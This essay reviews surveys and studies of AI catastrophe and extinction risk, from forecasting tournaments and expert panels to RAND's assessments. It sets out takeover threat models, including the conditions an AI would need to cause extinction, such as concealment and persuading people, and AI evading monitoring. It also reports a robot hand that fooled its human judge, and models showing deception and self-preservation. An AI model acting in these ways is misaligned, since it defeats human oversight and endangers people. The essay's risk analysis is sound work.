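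Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, describes a process with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. Next the Institute merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments. Participants could win money for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, so for those questions the Institute rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. It also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

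These were the final medians for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. They disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war, for which the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was only twice the superforecasters'. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive cannot explain much of the disagreement over risk this century. The superforecasters gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, on the condition that Nick Bostrom agreed it existed. Dividing their 2.1% risk estimate by that 75% gives a risk of about 3% if AGI arrives,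 whereas Ord's figures imply about 20%.

Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers may have encouraged them to stay close to the consensus. Selection was also a problem. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and experts willing to spend months on a tournament about the end of the world may be unusually worried about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of the dispute. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a "concerned" group, all experts, who gave a median chance of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators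 would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong and whether people would have time to respond.

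### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

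This makes it harder to defend the superforecasters' low risk figures on their track record, at least where those figures assume slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' higher figures are right. The two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament's resolved questions, and people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about AI in the long run. A forecaster who misjudged AI's performance in a mathematics contest could still be right that a capable AI wouldn't kill hundreds of millions of people.

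A later panel appears to have repeated the mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, an Institute project that repeatedly surveys the same large group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

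In a survey wave about AI research, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that this was probably a substantial underestimate, based on results that appeared soon after the survey closed, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

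### Risk in a slow world and a rapid one

If forecasters keep misjudging the pace of AI, a risk estimate that includes their unstated guess about pace will inherit the error. The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, addressed this by having experts estimate the risk under stated assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The middle row, from the same wave, shows the estimate without any assumption about progress.

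| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt when progress is faster. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to trigger protective laws.

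The assumed pace is now an explicit input, so readers who disagree with the panel about AI progress can replace that part and keep the rest. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first wave the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. With those weights, the overall 5% risk by 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4% in the middle scenario:

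0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

The missing figure falls between the other two, which is reassuring because a panel's medians don't have to be consistent with one another. A reader who thought the rapid scenario 60% likely and the slow one 10% likely would get about 7.5% instead.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* disputed the summary, with some reason. The question asked what share of panellists would pick each scenario as the best match in 2030, so the weights are only a rough guide to how likely respondents think each scenario is. Someone who was 60% sure of slow progress might expect nearly everyone to choose "slow" if it happened, or expect the panel to be split whatever happened.

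The scenarios also describe how advanced AI is by 2030, which is closer to a timeline than to a takeoff speed. AI could still be only an assistant in 2030 and then take off within months in 2045, which may partly explain why the slow scenario's risk grows 25-fold between 2030 and 2100. Speed itself may not cause all of the extra risk, since a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation.

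The medians suggest that the experts did not have Bostrom's fast takeoff in mind. If the first superintelligence decided the outcome, most of the risk would come early. In the rapid scenario, however, the medians imply a hazard rate (the yearly chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet) of about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that. Half of the century's risk therefore comes after 2050, at least 20 years after AI has matched the best people.

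LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median forecast was 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for any catastrophe. With no assumption about progress, the medians were 5% and 10%. The difference is about five percentage points in both cases, so the panel seems to have treated the risk from other causes as roughly fixed.

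Respondents disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Those who gave it a larger share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats as large risks in their own right. The dispute is partly about classification, because an engineered pandemic can be counted under either AI or pandemics if AI made it easier to start.

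### Smaller disasters in the same survey

The same panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic on this question, at 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both expert groups thought that if such an event happened, it had an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one in four chance by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

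The panel's forecasts of political harm also depended on the pace of AI progress. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian states, and the panel expected that number to stay about the same until 2040 when it made no assumption about progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, all democracies, would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that three would. Respondents who expected more cases cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

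The median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase fraud.

The experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because both models were already available, but it was similar enough to suggest that the panel may have underestimated the pace of events here as well.

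### A million deaths or 800 million

The results of another large study, from June 2026, seem much more pessimistic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030.

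The highest Delphi figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or copying itself. The figures were 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power, and 16.6% for races between developers or states. The LEAP experts' figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%, about a seventieth of the highest Delphi figure.

Most of that difference comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. In the Delphi study it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. The LEAP threshold is more than 800 million deaths. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a disaster can meet the Delphi definition through financial losses alone while killing relatively few people.

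LEAP's question about smaller disasters uses the same $100 billion figure as the Delphi study, so the two can be compared. The LEAP panel gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, which is in the same range as the Delphi figures for single risks. The LEAP panel's answer changes about fiftyfold when the threshold changes.

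The comparison leaves a gap unexplained, because the 16% covers every kind of AI disaster, while each Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The Delphi risks overlap heavily, and an AI that helped to make a bioweapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined chance should therefore be much lower than 85%, though it can't be lower than the largest single figure. The Delphi panel also counted harms that LEAP's question left out, such as the loss of privacy or democracy, which could explain some of the gap.

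The reported estimates also depend on the type of average used. Saeri and colleagues report means, and LEAP reports medians. If nine people put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is about 10%.

Assumptions about safety measures explain much less. The Delphi figures above come from a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new protections against AI, whereas LEAP's forecasters could assume whatever new laws they thought likely. The Delphi panel also considered a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even in that scenario, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed above 5%. The risk from dangerous capabilities therefore fell by roughly half at most,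 compared with a fiftyfold effect from the threshold.

MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established risk management systems would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That would be true if the 10% were a measured failure rate for a dam or a reactor, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also caution that small changes to the severity scale could push individual risks above or below 10%. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for deciding whether any exceeds a legal limit.

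*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a narrower risk, a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought this was years away, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that a model had already done it. The experts also judged that stronger safeguards on models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, nearly offsetting the increase from AI.

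### Forecasts made by AI

Panels are slow, and experts get tired of answering questions. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes and update their forecasts as events change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes the median of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, they gave these figures on 10 September, shown beside those of LEAP's experts:

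| | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: LEAP experts | Any catastrophe: AIRO | Any catastrophe: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.01% for the next 12 months and 0.47% by 2030. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

AIRO also examines how risk forecasts depend on AI progress, using an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have reached in six months, then forecasts the risk if progress is faster or slower than that. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. This increase is much smaller than the difference between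 LEAP's scenarios, as expected for a modest surprise over half a year.

The Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so the result is weak evidence that the models' forecasts for 2100 are accurate. The models have also learned from human writing, including many arguments about AI risk and the results of earlier surveys, so their 12.3% for 2100 is not independent confirmation of the AI experts' nearly identical 12% in the 2022 tournament. AIRO is more promising for tracking how estimates respond to news, because the same models can answer the same question every week.

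### Are the numbers fit for policy?

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in an essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They said that a forecaster who wants a government to restrict people's freedom must be able to justify the estimate to people who disagree. In their view, these estimates rest only on personal judgement because there are no past cases or agreed theory to base them on, and expressing that judgement as a percentage does not make it more reliable.

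Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superforecasters' good record on ordinary questions, such as elections, doesn't show skill at judging very rare events. A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. If none of them happens, the first forecaster could easily be right, because even at 1% each there was a 37% chance of that result. It would take hundreds of cases to tell the two forecasters apart, and there are no cases of human extinction to use.

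They also suspected that published estimates were too high, because people who think AI could end the world are more likely to study the subject. The form of the question can also change the answers enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the typical answer was less than one in a million. People clearly did not have a stable probability in mind before they were asked.

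Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments respond to AI risk with policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk was large or negligible, such as more transparency from AI companies and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They opposed costly restrictions whose justification depends on a particular probability.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, defends a more modest use of forecasts, which is to track how people's beliefs about risks are changing and what they expect different policies to achieve. Other forecasters add that a government that spends heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe, or spends nothing, is already acting on some view of how likely one is, even if it refuses to write down a probability. An explicit number at least lets others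 challenge that view.

This reply is good as far as it goes, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable. LEAP's 0.3% chance of losing more than 800 million people by 2030 implies an expected loss of at least 2.4 million lives, which would justify a great deal of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this calculation treats 0.3% as a measurement. Their objection matters most for expensive and restrictive policies, which might make sense at 3% but not at 0.03%. It matters less for cheap precautions, because every figure in the LEAP table leads to the same decision about them.

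Conditional forecasts are more reliable than absolute ones. The biosecurity experts may have been right that DNA screening would remove most of the increase from AI, even if they were wrong about the absolute risk of an epidemic. The condition in their forecast was also met, so officials could use the answer immediately. LEAP's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress is useful in the same way, although nobody can check it directly because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

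Public debate, including most headlines, has largely ignored how forecasts define catastrophe, although the LEAP panel's estimates range from 0.3% to 62% depending on the size of the disaster and the deadline. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher.

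Some recent surveys measure how much risk people would accept instead of how much they expect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in exchange for leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported that survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view at a 2% risk or a 20% one, so the result is better evidence of how much danger researchers will tolerate than of how much they expect.

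## RAND's assessments of AI as a catastrophic and extinction risk

In October 2024 the US government published its first official assessment of global catastrophic risk, written by RAND. The assessment compared AI with five other hazards and gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. In 2025 RAND also published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In both, RAND expresses much less concern about AI taking control than Ord or Carlsmith do.

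### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It sets no minimum number of deaths. It defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, leaving out the permanent loss of potential that Bostrom and Ord include.

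The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", but does not name AI. RAND interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

Congress required a report within a year and another every ten years. Each had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall in the next ten years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department.

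*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) measures catastrophe by deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in societies and "reduced human capability", which covers losses of health, relationships and control over one's surroundings. The RAND team reasoned that a disaster could kill few people and still bring civil society to a halt. The assessment also includes slow harms, such as those that might build up as AI spreads through critical infrastructure. RAND could therefore count an AI scenario as catastrophic even if deaths fell far short of the 10% mortality threshold that forecasting panels use.

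### Six hazards compared

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
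| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, poor for tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, unclear when and where | Constant |

Two of these figures convert easily into the 30-year estimates that Congress wanted, but the AI row has no figure to convert. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of an impact by a three-kilometre asteroid is about three in a million.

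The assessment is also inconsistent about whether AI risk is increasing. Willis and colleagues write in their summary that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine the "extent or magnitude" of changes in the risk. In their final chapter, they say it is difficult to determine the changes at all, but a table in the same chapter marks the risk as increasing. According to the AI chapter, the risk is also expected to grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. Willis and colleagues probably meant that the risk would rise by an unknown amount, but someone who read only the summary could think they had no view on the direction.

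### Planning without probabilities

Willis and colleagues did not focus on probabilities because evidence is sparse for many of the hazards and they doubted that expert elicitation would work well for a risk as new as AI. They cited the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, but only as a sign of what the field believes. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it revealed. People's decisions can quickly change the risk of nuclear war, for example, but not the orbit of an undiscovered asteroid.

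The Act only partly allowed for this. The words "where reasonably feasible and credible" apply to the estimates for individual threats but not to the estimate of total risk, which RAND's summary does not include.

RAND replaced probabilities with an approach designed for deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Planners imagine a wide range of futures and test every plan against all of them. They choose a plan that does tolerably well across the range, even if another would do better in the most likely future, and revise it as they learn more.

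An invented example shows how planners can choose without probabilities. A government can do nothing about AI, monitor it or pause its development. The table gives each plan's total cost in three possible futures, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 100.

| Plan | AI is safe | AI fails in ways that monitoring usually catches | AI evades monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
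| Monitor | 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Pause | 30 | 30 | 30 |

One common test compares plans by their largest regret, which is the most each could fall short of the best plan for the same future. With only the first two futures, monitoring is the best choice because its largest regret is 1, compared with 30 for the pause and 79 for doing nothing. Adding the third future raises monitoring's largest regret to 71 and makes the pause the best choice.

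Including the third future required judging whether it was plausible enough, but not estimating its probability. That judgment can matter as much as a probability would, and it is harder for outsiders to challenge because it doesn't look like an estimate. For AI, the most important such judgment is how seriously to take the possibility that a system escapes human control.

### AI as an amplifier

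Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, the RAND researchers responsible for the AI chapter, say AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own, as an asteroid or a virus does. They therefore treat it mainly as a risk amplifier and compare it to pouring gas on a fire. In their account, AI mostly worsens dangers that already come from human decisions, because algorithms can influence those decisions or take them over.

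AI can lead to a catastrophe because someone uses it to cause one or because AI in an important system behaves in ways its users did not want. Much of the chapter is about the second possibility, and its examples are mostly modest. In one 2017 experiment, Christiano and his colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball and had a person judge whether it succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab. In another study, facial analysis software trained mostly on images of lighter-skinned people misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Mistakes like these become catastrophic only if people rely on the system for a task where a mistake could kill millions.

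In the simplest nuclear scenario, a badly designed AI system in nuclear command and control causes an unintended launch. Kalra and Lathrop consider this the least likely scenario. They think AI is much more likely to contribute to a human mistake, for instance if a system that advises commanders wrongly reported an incoming attack and a leader ordered retaliation. A government might also start a war deliberately because it overestimated its technology. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting the other to be able to strike back, and a government might stop expecting this if it believed AI could help it destroy all of its rival's weapons first.

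AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being part of any nuclear system. If better AI surveillance made one country's weapons easier to find, that country would have reason to worry about losing them. AI-enabled military deception could feed an arms race and reduce trust between rivals. RAND recommends that people continue to oversee AI decisions in high-risk areas. This would help most with the accidental launch and less with the other routes, because a person already makes the final decision in those.

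At a panel discussion reported in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Edward Geist, who worked on the assessment's nuclear chapter, called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity," a description that fits the nuclear scenarios well.

AI could give more people the specialist knowledge needed to cause a pandemic deliberately. Kalra and Lathrop stress that an attacker would also need physical tools and would face a long path from theory to practice. Their RAND colleague Jeff Alstott was more worried, and told the panel that knowledge had historically been the barrier to biological weapons and that AI could remove it. How much AI amplifies the risk depends on who is right. The biosecurity experts described earlier, who expected certain AI abilities to make a large human-caused epidemic five times as likely, were closer to Alstott.

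The chapter is less convincing on the environment. Kalra and Lathrop say AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as people are, "which seems high as it is". That is hard to reconcile with the assessment's own climate chapter, which gives warming above 4°C a less than 1% chance and does not classify 2°C as globally catastrophic. Kalra and Lathrop are more careful about finance and infrastructure. A fault in new trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012, but they argue that whether such failures become a global catastrophe depends on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are.

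The RAND researchers also note that AI could reduce several of the same risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development or helping to detect asteroids. They found too little evidence that AI's effect on existing dangers would produce a global catastrophe within 30 years. They think existing and near-future AI could amplify these dangers, so this part of the assessment depends little on how quickly AI improves.

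### The judgment on takeover

The AI chapter has only a few paragraphs on the pace of progress. Some researchers expect more computing power and data to bring tremendous gains. Others expect progress to slow because those inputs will run short or bring diminishing returns. New methods could still sustain progress, particularly if AI can improve itself. Kalra and Lathrop note that AI will be harder to understand and control as it approaches or passes human intelligence. They don't say which view of progress they find more plausible, and they give no timeline or estimate of takeoff speed.

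They nevertheless make a judgment that depends on both, writing that there is "no compelling evidence" that a highly capable AI could take over and disempower humanity in the next 30 years, or by about 2054. They call the chance of this happening within a century unknowable, and describe such scenarios as thought exercises in philosophical AI circles.

They offer thin support for this in a footnote, which cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper arguing that apparent jumps in language models' abilities may be a mirage. A system does not have to be conscious to pursue a goal that harms people. The paper on jumps concerns whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually, which bears more on whether advances will surprise people than on how capable AI will eventually become. Someone could accept both works and still expect AI to surpass people by 2040.

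There is also a difference between having no evidence that something will happen and having evidence that it won't. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre. If they see none of these on a collision course, the chance that one exists falls about twentyfold, because a dangerous asteroid would probably have shown up. An AI takeover in the 2040s might have left few convincing signs in 2024. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate and thinks that, even if a takeover were coming, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no compelling evidence by 2024. Seeing none should lower the estimate only to

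(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4.5%

In a note on their methods, Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in a prediction does not mean that the event is unlikely. They found little evidence about the risk of a deliberately engineered pandemic but did not dismiss it as a thought exercise.

A government needs some standard of evidence, or it would have to spend money on every disaster that anyone can describe. This is a good reason not to reorganise national policy around one takeover scenario, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since testing advanced systems for signs of deception costs little and would provide some of the missing evidence.

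The chapter also became outdated quickly. Kalra and Lathrop described existing AI as narrow, producing outputs for a single kind of task, which was already a poor description of the chatbots they discussed. Nine months after the assessment came out, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This makes a confident 30-year judgment harder to defend, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

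### What an amplifier leaves out

Calling AI an amplifier implies that the risk has another source. AI could make nuclear war more likely, for example, only because nuclear weapons exist. The risk that people lose control of AI systems exists only because of AI, so the term does not fit it, although a system that escaped control might use existing weapons.

The chapter does discuss AI takeover, and a chart in the assessment shows "unaligned AGI" as a danger with global consequences and poor evidence. But Kalra and Lathrop ask what catastrophe would follow if people lost control, as though losing control were harmless in itself. The assessment's own framework counts the loss of human capabilities as a consequence, and control over one's surroundings is one of those capabilities. The permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone should therefore qualify as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

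Other researchers were already describing the danger more directly. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) appeared in *Science* five months before the assessment, and RAND posted the paper on its own website. The paper lists an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI systems alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use.

RAND's March 2024 panel helps explain the emphasis. None of the five experts quoted in the newsletter chose a sudden takeover when asked about the biggest risks from AI. Kalra said she worried less about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and income inequality. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the assessment's definitions and methods, feared a "slow-moving catastrophe" that would gradually weaken people's institutions and their ability to direct their own lives. His concern is closer to loss of control than to amplification,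 and it does not depend on how fast AI capabilities advance.

### Could AI kill everyone?

RAND's second study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was much narrower and asked only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of forecasts that put a percentage on extinction and instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

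One conclusive scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the team could have missed one. The team examined three technologies commonly considered existential threats: nuclear weapons, biological pathogens and the means of changing the climate.

The RAND team concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to reach them all, and the team did not expect fallout and nuclear winter to kill the rest. Ord reached a similar view of nuclear war. The team considered a pandemic a more plausible extinction threat, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would be especially hard to infect. Ordinary climate change would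 not cause extinction, because some places would remain habitable. The team could not rule out extinction from deliberate heating on a far greater scale, though this would require an enormous industrial effort that escaped international monitoring.

Vermeer's conclusion was that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about but not impossible. It could not happen by accident in any of the scenarios. An AI would need all of the following:

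- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone

Preventing any one of these four would prevent the extinction. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build a system that met them all, perhaps without intending to.

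Causing human extinction would be difficult partly because it would take a long time. Large industrial projects and changes to the climate are slow, and the AI would have to keep pursuing scattered survivors long after society began to collapse. The slower a threat develops, the more chances people have to notice it and respond. A fast takeoff would not entirely remove this protection, because even a very fast-thinking AI would have to wait for industrial and atmospheric processes. But it might make the AI much better at hiding, which would make the extra time less useful.

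The study also shows a limit of the amplifier view. If extinction cannot happen by accident, AI that only makes wars or outbreaks more likely is unlikely to cause it. The remaining danger comes from a system that pursues extinction and evades the people trying to stop it, or from people who build such a system for that purpose. The first case is a form of the takeover scenario that the 2024 assessment set aside.

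Vermeer does not think the result justifies stopping AI development, because stopping would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitoring for pandemics and funding AI safety research. The first three would be worthwhile even if AI posed no extinction risk.

### Control before extinction

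The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three technologies RAND had chosen. This is true, but the objection would apply to any study of the subject, and a critic could always claim that there is some method nobody has thought of.

Its other, stronger objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI seeking power would likewise only have to break people's ability or will to resist. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means, however slowly, so a slow onset would protect people only while they could still respond.

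The Rotterdam comparison understates the difficulty of a takeover, because Germany also had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI would need people or machines to do the same, so Vermeer's condition about physical control still applies. A commenter on the reply defended RAND for deliberately limiting the study to extinction. That limit is reasonable for the study itself, but it means the study can't be used to show that AI poses little existential risk. Permanent disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and Vermeer's team did not examine it.

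The Observatory also noted that the full study expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. His team saw a serious risk that AI could deceive officials with authority over nuclear weapons or take unauthorised control of nuclear systems. The team ruled these out as extinction threats because it expected people to survive a nuclear winter. A war that left survivors could still easily meet the 10% threshold.

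### How the view has changed since

RAND researchers hold different views on AI, and several soon gave loss of control more attention. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call loss-of-control risks "increasingly plausible" and say they remain unaddressed. They point to warning signs that researchers have found in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves.

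RAND's later work differs most from its 2024 assessment on emergency planning. In 2024, Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the routes to catastrophe were too uncertain to plan for. Somani and colleagues devote a whole report to the response. They found that governments and companies have no agreed definition of a loss-of-control incident or clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommend settling both, running regular exercises and preparing ways to contain a system quickly. They also warn that containment may fail if the system gains substantial resources before anyone detects it, so their plan is more useful in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

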